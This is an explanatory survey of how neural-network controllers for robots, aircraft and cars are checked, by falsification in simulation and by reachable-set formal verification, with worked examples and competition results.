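# Simulation-based testing and formal verification of neural-network controllers

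## Neural-network controllers and the two ways of checking them

A neural-network controller is a program that steers a machine using a trained neural network. At short, regular intervals it takes in measurements such as position, speed and heading, and outputs a command, such as a steering angle or an amount of thrust. Drones, cars and legged robots all use such controllers. Engineers train the network rather than writing its rules by hand, for instance by having it imitate an existing controller or by rewarding good behaviour over many trials. Training produces several thousand numbers, often far more, that nobody can check by reading.

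There are two main ways of checking a neural-network controller. In simulation, engineers run the controller against a computer model of the machine from many starting situations and look for failures. In formal verification, they try to prove mathematically that no run allowed by a model breaks a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) gives the usual case for simulation, which is that these systems are often too complex for formal verification and that trials on the real machine can be too dangerous during development. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) notes that industry relies on sampled runs because they scale to large systems, but that such runs cannot give a formal guarantee. Because the two methods have similar starting points,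 *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) teaches them within a single framework.

### The closed loop

Control engineers call the machine and its surroundings the plant. The plant has a state x, which is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and equations of motion

x′ = f(x, u),

where x′ is the rate at which the state changes and u is the command. The network supplies u, though not continuously. At times 0, δ, 2δ and so on it reads the state and computes u = π(x), where π stands for the whole network, and the machine then holds that command fixed until the next reading. The held command moves the plant, and the plant's new state determines the next command. Controller and plant acting on each other in this way, step after step, form a closed loop.

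A feedforward network, the usual kind in this work, passes its input through a series of layers and keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and applies a simple function to each result. The commonest such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verification tool, take a miniature case apart:

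f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3.

Multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply the ReLU, add 3. An input of 0 gives 3, and so does every other input up to 0.5. Beyond that the output climbs by 2 for each unit of input, so an input of 2 gives 6. The graph is two straight pieces joined at a kink. A network with two hidden layers computes

u = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

with tables of weights W and lists of constants b, and its graph is the same sort of thing in more dimensions: flat pieces, possibly a huge number of them, joined along creases.

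### One specification, written out

Neither method can start until somebody has said exactly what the controller must do. That statement is the specification. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a yearly friendly competition in which research groups try their verification tools on a common set of closed loops, and one of the twelve loops is a small robot that has to get past an obstacle to a goal. Its state has four numbers: horizontal position p, vertical position q, heading θ and speed ν. The network outputs two commands between −1 and 1, and the equations of motion are

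p′ = ν cos θ,  q′ = ν sin θ,  θ′ = u₁,  ν′ = u₂.

The first command is thus a rate of turn and the second an acceleration. The network has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units each, plus a final layer that squeezes the outputs into the permitted range, which comes to about 4,600 weights and constants. It issues a new command every 0.2 s. The specification runs:

- Start: p and q each lie anywhere in [2.9, 3.1], with θ = 0 and ν = 0.
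- Safety: at every moment from 0 to 6 s, the point (p, q) lies outside the obstacle [1, 2] × [1, 2].
- Reach: at 6 s, the point (p, q) lies inside the goal [−0.5, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0.5].

The task is difficult partly because the robot starts at rest and faces right, while the goal is down and to the left. The straight line from the middle of the start box to the middle of the goal also crosses the square obstacle from corner to corner. The network has thirty commands to turn the robot or back it up, steer it around the obstacle, and have it in the goal when the run ends.

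The last two lines of the specification are independent. A network that always outputs zero satisfies the safety line, because the robot never moves, but fails the reach line from every start. A network that drives the robot straight down the diagonal might satisfy the reach line and fail the safety line. In general, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a reach property requires that the machine attains a goal within a time limit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while people are using it (safety) and must visit the break room at some point (which the paper calls a guarantee property).

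The general reach property in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) requires each run to be inside the goal at some step up to the time limit. The competition's robot has to be there at exactly 6 s, so a run that crosses the goal at 5 s and has left it by 6 s would satisfy the general property but violate the competition's. A collision is visible as soon as it happens, whereas a failure to arrive shows only once the time is up. Without a time limit, no finite run could show that failure.

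### What a run settles and what a proof settles

The specification must hold for infinitely many runs, one from each point of the start box, so a single run that ends at (0.7, 0) refutes it. The starting state of such a run is a counterexample, and anybody with the simulator can replay it. For the navigation robot, a counterexample is two numbers, the initial p and q. If the specification allows disturbances such as wind, the counterexample includes those too. Refutation can take very little simulation. Sasaki and colleagues report that in the competition's airplane benchmark, one run from the top corner of the starting set leaves the permitted region within seven control periods, or 0.7 s of flight.

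Strictly, a failing run disproves the claim only for the simulated system, which approximates the equations of motion. For this reason, the team behind CORA, one of the competing tools, rechecks each failing run with a rigorous method before reporting a violation.

Passing runs prove much less. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 over the start box has 21 × 21 = 441 starting points. Even if all 441 runs succeed, runs that start between those points may fail. If the network goes wrong on a patch a thousandth of a unit wide, that patch covers one part in 40,000 of the box, and the grid can easily miss it. Neighbouring starts usually give neighbouring runs, but turning that into a guarantee requires a bound on how fast neighbouring runs can drift apart, and finding such a bound is already a step towards a proof.

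Rare failures of this sort exist in heavily tested systems. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied an early version of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replace a large lookup table and issue turn commands once a second. They ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, the number of encounters in an earlier evaluation of the system. For encounters in which the two aircraft were also closing in altitude, they ran a hundred batches and found 0.07 collisions per batch on average. That is about seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the hundred batches contained none, and an engineer who ran only one batch would most likely have seen no collisions. Bak and Tran's own method, which works backwards from the collision states, usually found a collision somewhere in the system's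 operating range in under a minute on a large server. Uniform random sampling is the weakest form of simulation, and a directed search for counterexamples, which researchers call falsification, should do better, but failing to find a counterexample this way does not prove that none exists.

A proof does cover the points in between, because a verifier computes with sets of states. The reachable set at time t is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at t after a permitted start. Computing it exactly is usually too hard, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation stays clear of the obstacle throughout the 6 s, so does every run of the model. If it fits inside the goal at 6 s, every run ends in the goal. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model it analysed.

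Now suppose that the computed set at 6 s stretches from p = −0.4 to p = 0.6, which is 0.1 beyond the goal. Some run may end in that excess region, or the excess may come only from the approximation, and we cannot tell which from the set alone. Akinwande and colleagues make this point in *Closing the Loop* about the bounds that most current network verifiers use, which are sound but may still be too loose to certify anything. A tool can therefore prove the specification, disprove it with a counterexample, or return "unknown".

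An unknown reflects the tool and its settings as much as the controller. For one of the double-pendulum controllers in the 2026 competition, CORA returned unknown after 5.6 s. CROWN-Reach, a rival tool, proved the same specification in 67 s after cutting the starting set into 225 pieces, and a third tool, JuliaReach, proved it in about 14 minutes. (A verifier that returned unknown for every question would be perfectly sound. It would also be useless, which is why soundness by itself is not much of a boast.)

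A proof establishes only what its theorem states. A theorem about the box [2.9, 3.1] does not apply when the navigation robot starts at p = 3.2, and a proof of the safety line does not show that the robot arrives.

### The network alone and the network in its loop

Much of the research on neural-network verification leaves out the plant and only proves properties of the network's outputs for a given set of inputs. Researchers call this open-loop verification and hold a competition for it. The aircraft networks are common test cases. For example, one property is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

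Bak and Tran argue that this falls well short of safety. Whether the two aircraft avoid each other depends on how the controlled aircraft responds to the turn command and on what the networks command in the seconds that follow. In the most worrying of their closed-loop counterexamples, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight, and the networks' commands turned it back into the intruder's path.

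Repetition can also magnify an error that looks harmless in any single command. Suppose a plant's state is a single number x that follows x_next = 0.9x + u, where u is the command. Suppose also that the right command is always u = 0, so any deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step, but a trained network outputs 0.2x instead. If the training data contain only states up to 0.01 in size, the network's error on them is at most 0.002, so it passes a check of the network alone with a tolerance of 0.005. With the network in the loop, however, the state follows x_next = 1.1x, and a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.17 after thirty steps and about 3 after sixty.

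Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied controllers that learn to imitate an expert from recorded runs, without knowing the plant's equations. They proved that on some tasks, even when the plant is stable both by itself and under the expert, every smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in operation that exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their experiment on such a plant, which they built to produce this worst case, sending no command at all eventually beat every learned controller. Expert data that cover a wide enough spread of states remove the problem, and controllers that commit to several commands at a time suffered less from it. Still, the result means that a small error on the training data is poor evidence of how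 a controller will perform in the loop.

### The proof's model, the simulator and the real machine

A closed-loop check includes the plant, but always as a description of the real machine. The proof's model is the set of equations and assumptions that the verifier analyses. The simulator is a program that computes runs, typically by advancing the state in small time steps. A difference between any two of the proof's model, the simulator and the real machine is a model gap, and a result obtained for one does not automatically hold for another.

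The navigation robot's equations describe a point without width that turns on the spot and obeys every command immediately. A real robot could keep its centre outside the obstacle, as the safety condition requires, and still scrape its side along the wall. Bak and Tran list their own idealisations: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors have no noise, and the controlled aircraft follows each command exactly and immediately. These favourable assumptions strengthen their finding of collisions, because sensor noise cannot explain those collisions, but they limit what a proof establishes. Bak and Tran's proof of safety when the controlled aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second depends on every one of these idealisations. It also applies to an altered controller, which rounds the state to a grid before the networks run, so the original networks remain unproved even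 at those speeds.

Even a small gap can matter. In another benchmark from the report by Sasaki and colleagues, a network controls a single pendulum, updating its torque command every 0.05 s and holding it between updates. Three tools proved that the system meets its specification. The fourth tool, immrax, cannot represent held commands, so its developers assumed that the network updates its command continuously. Under that assumption, the same network fails the specification, because a run from a corner of the starting set has not entered the permitted range of angles by the deadline of 0.5 s. Both verdicts are correct, but for different loops, and which one applies to an actual pendulum depends on how its electronics deliver the command.

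## How simulation searches for a failing run

The simplest way to look for a failure is to draw starting states at random, run the controller from each, and count the failures. If runs are independent and each fails with probability r, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r = 3/n. An engineer who sees no failures in n runs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and claiming a rate below one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

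The same formula gives the chance of missing an existing failure. If a randomly sampled start has a 1/10,000 chance of leading to failure, then 10,000 random runs will miss every failure with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In the aircraft study by Bak and Tran, one batch of 1.5 million encounters without a collision would have supported a collision rate below two in a million. Their hundred batches put the rate near one in 21 million, so the bound from a single batch would have been correct but would not have ruled out collisions.

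The bound assumes that the runs are independent draws and that the controller stays the same. If the team retrains the network after a failure, they have to restart the count. The bound also assumes that the engineer samples each situation as often as the machine will encounter it. Suppose the engineer samples the navigation robot's starts evenly over the start box, but a charging dock releases the real robot near one corner 90% of the time. A failing region around that corner can have only a 1/10,000 chance of being sampled on each run, yet contain most of the real starts.

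How quickly random sampling finds a failure can depend heavily on which input signals are allowed. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a sister category of the verification competition, in which tools search for failing runs. A car with an automatic gearbox must stay in first gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it, and the tests vary the throttle and brake over time. When those inputs could be any piecewise continuous signals, random sampling found a failure in one of ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs each. With the same car and requirement, but inputs that had to jump between constant levels at fixed times, it found a failure in every attempt, after about 20 runs on average.

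### Scoring a run

Random sampling wastes information, because it records only that a run passed and ignores how narrowly. Falsification uses the margin. It first needs the requirement in a form that a program can score, and the usual choice is signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. Its two main operators are G[a,b], "at every moment from a to b", and F[a,b], "at some moment from a to b". The navigation robot's specification becomes

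G[0,6](p < 1 or p > 2 or q < 1 or q > 2) and F[6,6](|p| ≤ 0.5 and |q| ≤ 0.5).

The first half keeps the robot out of the obstacle and the second half puts it in the goal at 6 s.

A few rules turn such a formula and a recorded run into a single number, the robustness value. It is positive if the run meets the specification and negative if the run breaks it, and its size is the margin. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard version:

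- A comparison scores its own slack, so p > 2 scores p − 2.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign.
- G takes the smallest score over its interval and F takes the largest.

One run starts at (3, 3) with the robot facing right, so the network backs it up. The acceleration command is −1 for the first second and then 0, which leaves the robot reversing to the left at speed 1. From 2.4 s to 4.0 s, a turn command of 0.98 rotates the robot a quarter turn, and it curves around the obstacle's top left corner. It then backs straight down until time runs out.

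For the obstacle, the score at each moment is the largest of 1 − p, p − 2, 1 − q and q − 2. It is 1 while the robot reverses along q = 3, dips to 0.66 in the middle of the turn, at about (0.34, 2.66), and is at least 0.92 on the way down. G takes the smallest of these scores, 0.66. At 6 s the robot is at about (0.08, −0.02), which leaves a slack of 0.42 in p and 0.48 in q, so the goal half scores 0.42. The "and" takes the smaller of the two halves' scores, so the run's robustness value is 0.42.

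If the network had begun the same turn 0.6 s sooner, the robot would still have cleared the obstacle, by 0.28, but it would have finished at about (0.68, −0.62). The goal half would then score −0.18, and so would the whole run.

### Letting an optimiser choose the next run

A falsification tool works in a loop. It picks a starting state and any inputs or disturbances, simulates the run and computes its robustness value. If the value is negative, the tool has found a counterexample and stops. Otherwise it passes the value to an optimiser, which proposes the next run, and the loop continues until the budget runs out. If the loop finds no failure, the 3/n bound does not apply, because the runs are not independent draws. Some verifiers use a cruder search before attempting a proof. CORA, as Sasaki and colleagues describe, first tries random runs.

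Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through an example with the same gearbox car, whose speed must now stay at or below 120 for the first 20 s. Each test is a list of ten numbers, seven describing the throttle over 50 s and three describing the brake. With no braking, full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards brings the car to 119.6 within the 20 s, which gives a robustness value of about 0.4. Full throttle at all seven points is a counterexample, because it brings the car to 120.2, for a robustness value of about −0.2.

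The robustness value has kinks because the scoring rules use minima and maxima, and it can have many local low points. Most tools therefore use optimisers that need no derivatives, and they differ mainly in how they choose the next run. The table gives results from the 2026 competition on two requirements for the gearbox car, with inputs that jump between constant levels. Each entry shows how many of ten attempts found a failure, followed by the average number of simulations in those successful attempts.

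| Tool | How it chooses the next run | Speed stays under 120 for 20 s | If engine stays under 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays under 50 for 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Independent draws | 0 | 10; 472 |
| ARIsTEO | Searches a cheap fitted model, replays hits on the original, refits | 0 | 4; 982 |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing on a blend of robustness and a score written by an engineer | 0 | 9; 294 |
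| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning with a reward at each step of the run | 10; 31 | 10; 53 |
| FlexiFal | Decision tree that predicts robustness | no result | 10; 265 |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the parts of the formula, then an evolutionary optimiser | 8; 473 | 10; 252 |
| GLLMPro | A large language model proposes batches of inputs | 10; 1 | 9; 317 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation on all the car's requirements at once | 5; 1,132 | 6; 782 |
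| Ψ-TaLiRo, Part-X | Splits the input space and samples the parts adaptively | 10; 31 | 10; 308 |

Khandait and colleagues do not name a best tool, and their results support this. Random sampling found no violation of the first requirement in 15,000 runs, yet on the second requirement it succeeded more often than four of the tools. The comparison is also rough. For instance, ConBO-LS had to split its 1,500 simulations among all the model's requirements.

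Several tools speed up the search by fitting a surrogate, a cheap approximation of the simulator, and looking for failures there. A surrogate can be wrong, so any failure found on it needs to be replayed on the original system. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a method that learns the equations of motion, searches them for a failing input, tests that input on the original system, and uses each false alarm to correct the learned equations. The competition's organisers also replay submitted inputs. They could not confirm some of the failures from FalCAuN, a tool that learns a finite-state approximation of the system, because FalCAuN checks the signals only at discrete moments and not between them.

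The strongest entrant of 2025, FReaK, did not compete in 2026. It fits a linear surrogate, computes that surrogate's reachable sets, and solves for the least robust run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared the 2025 results with their own tool, which asks a language model for one input at a time. The prompt contains the formula, the names of the signals, the results of recent runs, and the moment in each run that fixed its robustness value. Their tool ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements, and on six of them the very first simulation failed in all ten attempts. A purely numerical optimiser has nothing to go on before its first run, whereas a language model can use the words "speed" and "throttle". (The benchmarks are public and several are old, so some of the first guesses may be recall.)

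The language model did worse on neural-network controllers. In one benchmark, a network moves a levitating magnet to a requested position, where the magnet must settle within a small tolerance. The language model found a failure in one of ten attempts of up to 100 runs each. Random sampling found one in all ten, after 39 runs on average. The language model probably can't infer much from an input's name about which sequence of positions will make a trained network fail.

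### Where the search stalls

An optimiser needs the robustness value to change when the run changes. In the navigation example, the goal half determined the value, which was 0.42. A start that brought the robot 0.2 closer to the obstacle would still score 0.42, so the search could not detect that a collision was getting closer. Searching separately for a violation of each half fixes this particular case.

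The second requirement in the table has a worse version of this problem. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 50 minus the peak road speed in the first 8 s. If the engine peaks at 3,600 rpm and the car at 55, the score is the larger of 600 and −5. If the car peaks at 40 instead, the score is still 600. Road speed has no effect on the score until the engine's peak comes within 50 rpm of the limit. Researchers call this the scale problem, and ForeSee was designed largely to avoid it, by scoring some parts of the formula numerically and treating the others as simply true or false. Gears also cause flat stretches, because a gear is a whole number and most small changes to the throttle don't change it. The language-model tool found no failure for two of the four requirements about gear changes.

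The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of things to vary. The navigation robot's start is two numbers. Adding a gust in each of two directions during each of its thirty commands brings a test to 62 numbers, far too many to cover with a grid. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, describe similar growth in ordinary control code. A program with k branches that runs for H cycles has k^H possible paths, which is about 200 trillion for three branches and thirty cycles. Their tool discards groups of paths that a reachability calculation shows to be safe and simulates only the rest.

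A controller may also fail in several separate regions of the input space. A search that works downhill from a promising run ends at the nearest low point, and most tools stop at the first counterexample. After an engineer repairs that failure, the same search may find nothing even though another failure remains elsewhere. Restarting from many points helps, though nobody knows how many restarts are enough.

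One neural-network benchmark shows how much the verdict can depend on the tool. A recurrent network, which unlike a feedforward one keeps a memory, controls a steam condenser and must hold the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from 30 s to 35 s. In 2025 FReaK found a failing input in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average. In 2026 no tool that reported a result found a failure, and random sampling found none in 15,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, the random sampling supports a failure rate below 2 in 10,000, which may well be right even though failing inputs exist.

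Part-X tries to fill this gap by reporting a 95% confidence interval for the share of the input space that fails. It estimates this share by fitting a statistical model of the robustness value in each part of the space. On one requirement for an engine's fuel controller, the upper end of the interval was zero to the precision given, yet FlexiFal found failures in all ten attempts. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which presents FlexiFal, had already identified this requirement as one where most of the 2024 tools found nothing. On a benchmark with five cars in a line, the upper end was again zero, although Part-X had found failures in nine of ten attempts. A reported zero from Part-X therefore does not mean that there are no failures. The failing share may be tiny, and the interval is only as accurate as the fitted model. The 3/n bound is cruder, but it needs no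 model of how robustness varies between samples.

### Likely failures and rare ones

Robustness values don't measure likelihood, so a falsifier that controls the wind can return a gust that would never occur in practice. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) treat this search as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the learner controls the environment and the controller under test stays fixed. The simulator needs only four functions: load a state, advance one step under a given disturbance, report whether the run is over, and report whether it has failed.

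At each step the learner picks a disturbance, and its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the total reward for a run measures how likely the whole sequence is. A run that ends without a failure incurs a very large penalty, which grows with the distance from failure. The learner is therefore driven to find any failure first, then to look for more likely ones. If gusts follow a bell curve, for example, two gusts of 2 standard deviations are about 1.6 times as likely as one gust of 3 standard deviations in an otherwise calm run of the same length. If both sequences bring the robot down, the search should return the pair.

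Julian and colleagues used two learning methods. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of disturbance sequences. From each state, it usually follows the branch with the highest score, which is the estimated reward plus a bonus for rarely tried branches. Occasionally it adds a new branch and simulates the rest of the run with random disturbances to get a first estimate of the reward. Deep Q-learning trains a second neural network to predict the reward, so what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. Both methods work poorly when a disturbance consists of many numbers, because the number of possible disturbances grows exponentially. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, Julian and colleagues had to reduce each disturbed image to a single number to make the search practical.

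This search finds one or a few plausible ways to fail, which depend on the assumed probabilities of the disturbances, but it doesn't give a failure rate. To estimate that rate, engineers use importance sampling, which draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for this with weights. They weight each failing run by the true probability density of its conditions divided by the density used for sampling, and they count each passing run as zero. The average over all runs estimates the true failure rate.

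In a toy example, the robot misses its goal whenever a single gust, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, exceeds 4. The true failure rate is 3.2 in 100,000, and plain random sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it to within 10% (one standard error). If the gusts are drawn instead from the same curve shifted to centre on 4, half the runs fail, and about 450 runs give the same precision. A gust of exactly 4 then gets a weight of e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003.

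Suppose next that gusts below −4 also cause a miss. The true rate doubles, but samples centred on +4 almost never include a gust below −4, so the estimate stays at half the true value and its error bar is as narrow as before. An engineer varying one number would check both sides, but one varying 62 may not know how many separate regions of inputs cause failures. Importance sampling then misses the regions that were missed by the search that found the first failure.

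### From a scenario program to a test track

All these rates depend on a distribution over situations. For a car in traffic, somebody has to specify that distribution, and scenario languages exist for this purpose. In Scenic, one of the best known, a short program places the objects, gives each a behaviour, and states which quantities vary and over what range. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses a Scenic program of about ten lines for a car that turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The pedestrian sets off after 7 to 15 s, walks 4 to 7 m before hesitating, and hesitates for 1 to 3 s, with each value drawn uniformly from its range.

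Their experiment tested how well simulation results carry over to a real car, a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect obstacles in laser-scanner data. They built a digital copy of a test track in Concord, California, and sampled 1,294 cases from the Scenic program. They counted a case as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of the simulated cases.

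They then tested seven cases on the track in 23 runs, using a motorised platform to pull a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two cases had failed in simulation. Three had passed, but their values for the three quantities were close to those of failing cases, so the team called them marginal. The other two had only safe cases around them.

| Case | Closest approach in simulation (m) | Closest approach on the track, range over runs (m) | Unsafe track runs |
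|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06–6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 1.58–3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20–7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40–14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94–6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79–8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36–9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five (62.5%) were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the fifteen runs of cases that had passed in simulation, fourteen (93.3%) were safe. Simulation worked very well for choosing what to test on the track. Unsafe cases made up 2% of the simulated sample, and the two that the team picked produced five unsafe runs in a day's testing. But the results are weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and 68% to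 nearly 100% for the safe ones. The team also chose the cases by hand and left out a second group of simulated failures that the track equipment could not easily reproduce.

The third marginal case was the exception among the passing cases. Its simulated clearance was wider than that of the first safe case (5.85 m against 5.45 m), yet it produced a near miss at 1.94 m. Nearby cases in simulation had been a better warning than its own robustness value. This is a single run, but it suggests searching nearby cases before trusting a pass with a wide clearance.

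Fremont and colleagues also measured the gap between simulation and track directly. They fed the timings recorded in four track runs back into the simulator and simulated each run five times. They compared paths using the Skorokhod distance, a worst-case mismatch in which being 1 m off at one point, or 1 s late throughout, counts as 1. The distance ranged from 5 to 11 between track and simulated paths. It ranged from 1 to 4 among repeated simulations of the same run, because Apollo, or its connection to the simulator, did not behave identically each time. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope. An engineer could carry a guarantee from the simulator over to the road if the Skorokhod distance were small enough, but a distance of 5 or more is much too large when the safety threshold is 2.5 m.

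## How a reachable-set proof works, and why it can fail to decide

A search for failing runs tries starting states one at a time. A reachable-set verifier begins with the whole start box and repeats four steps for each control period:

1. Take a set that contains every state the machine can be in when the network reads its inputs. For the first period, this is the start box.
2. Bound the commands that the network can output for the states in that set.
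3. Put those states and commands through the plant's equations to get a set that contains every possible state at the next reading. If the plant moves continuously, also compute a set that covers the moments in between.
4. Compare these sets with the forbidden states and, when the time is up, with the goal. Then return to step 1 with the new set.

The navigation robot's first control period is easy to work out by hand. Its heading and speed start at 0, and the network's last layer keeps both commands between −1 and 1. After 0.2 s, heading and speed therefore lie in [−0.2, 0.2], p lies in [2.88, 3.12], and q is within 0.003 of its starting range. This calculation ignores the network's weights, but the bounds are tight enough for one period. Over all thirty periods, the command limits alone would let the robot end up 18 units from its start, and the computed set would include the obstacle,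 so a useful proof needs much tighter bounds on the network's outputs.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove soundness by a short induction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. If the set at one reading contains every reachable state, and steps 2 and 3 leave out no possible outcome, then the set at the next reading does too. Errors can therefore only make the sets too large. However, steps 2 and 3 treat any unreachable states in the set like reachable ones, so the excess from one period enters the next period's calculation and can grow there.

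### A stable system that gets the verdict "unknown"

A plant whose state is a single number x is enough to show how this goes wrong. The plant and its network are

next x = x + u,  u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

For positive x the second term is zero, and for negative x the first term is zero. Either way u = −0.5x, so every step halves x. A state that starts in [−1, 1] is therefore within 1/32, or about 0.03, of zero after five steps. If the specification requires |x| ≤ 0.1 at that point, the system meets it with a margin of about 0.07.

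The simplest bounding method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. For x in [−1, 1], both ReLUs lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which is its exact range. The plant equation then adds [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] to give [−1.5, 1.5]. The upper end combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, but the network outputs 0.5 only at x = −1. Each further step multiplies the interval by 1.5, so after five steps it is about [−7.6, 7.6]. The verdict is therefore "unknown", even though the system actually halves every deviation at each step.

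The calculation did not account for the link between state and command, which is that the network pushes x down when x is high and up when x is low. A sharper analysis of the network's output range would not help, because that range was already exact.

Linear bounds keep some of that link. They enclose each output between two straight-line functions of the input, and tools of the CROWN family are built on them. Li and colleagues give the rule for a ReLU whose input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number h:

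αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the kink with a slope that the user or the tool can choose. On [−1, 1] with α = 0.5, the rule gives 0.5z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5. ReLU(x) enters the plant equation with a minus sign, so its lower line gives the upper bound on the next state:

next x ≤ x − 0.5(0.5x) + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x + 0.25.

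By symmetry, next x ≥ 0.5x − 0.25, so the next state lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. The bound now shrinks at every step. In general, each step multiplies the radius by 1 − 0.5α.

| Bounds | Radius after 1 step | Radius after 5 steps | Is \|x\| ≤ 0.1 after 5 steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 1.5 | 7.6 | unknown |
| Linear, α = 0 | 1 | 1 | unknown |
| Linear, α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.24 | unknown |
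| Linear, α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | proved |
| True reachable set | 0.5 | 0.03 | yes |

All four calculations are sound, but three fail to decide an easy question. CROWN-type tools can tune α for each neuron by following the gradient of the final bound. Here α = 1 happens to remove the error completely, but in a network with hundreds of neurons, usually no choice of slopes does so.

For a deeper network, the tool performs the substitution backwards from the output. At each layer, it replaces every ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the number multiplying it, until only the network's inputs remain. Li and colleagues note that this takes about as long as computing a gradient, so a verifier can repeat it thousands of times.

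### Boxes, zonotopes and polynomials

When the state has several numbers, the shape of the set matters too. For example, suppose a plant turns a two-dimensional state by 45° at each step, and the set starts as a square that reaches 1 from the centre in each direction. After one turn the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it reaches √2, or about 1.41. The next step turns that whole box, so the box around the result is larger still. This growth is called wrapping error. After eight turns the true set is back where it began, but the box reaches 16.

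A zonotope avoids it. Each of its points has the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …,

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed arrows, and each factor β can be any number from −1 to 1. Turning the set only turns the arrows, so a rotation adds no error. Factors can also be shared between quantities. In the one-number example, the state is x = β₁, and a zonotope bound on the command is u = −0.5β₁ + 0.25β₂, where β₂ stands for the error in the two ReLU bounds. Adding them gives 0.5β₁ + 0.25β₂, with a radius of 0.75, the same as for linear bounds with α = 0.5. The shared factor β₁ lets half of x cancel.

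Zonotopes have flat sides, but a plant's dynamics often produce curved sets. For example, the robot's equation p′ = ν cos θ multiplies the speed by a curved function of the heading. A polynomial zonotope can represent curved sets because it allows products and powers of the factors. It can represent the curve of all pairs (β, β²) exactly, while an ordinary zonotope can only enclose it. Sums and products of polynomials are also polynomials, so a plant made only of sums and products adds no error, except from the simplifications that keep the number of terms from growing. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes.

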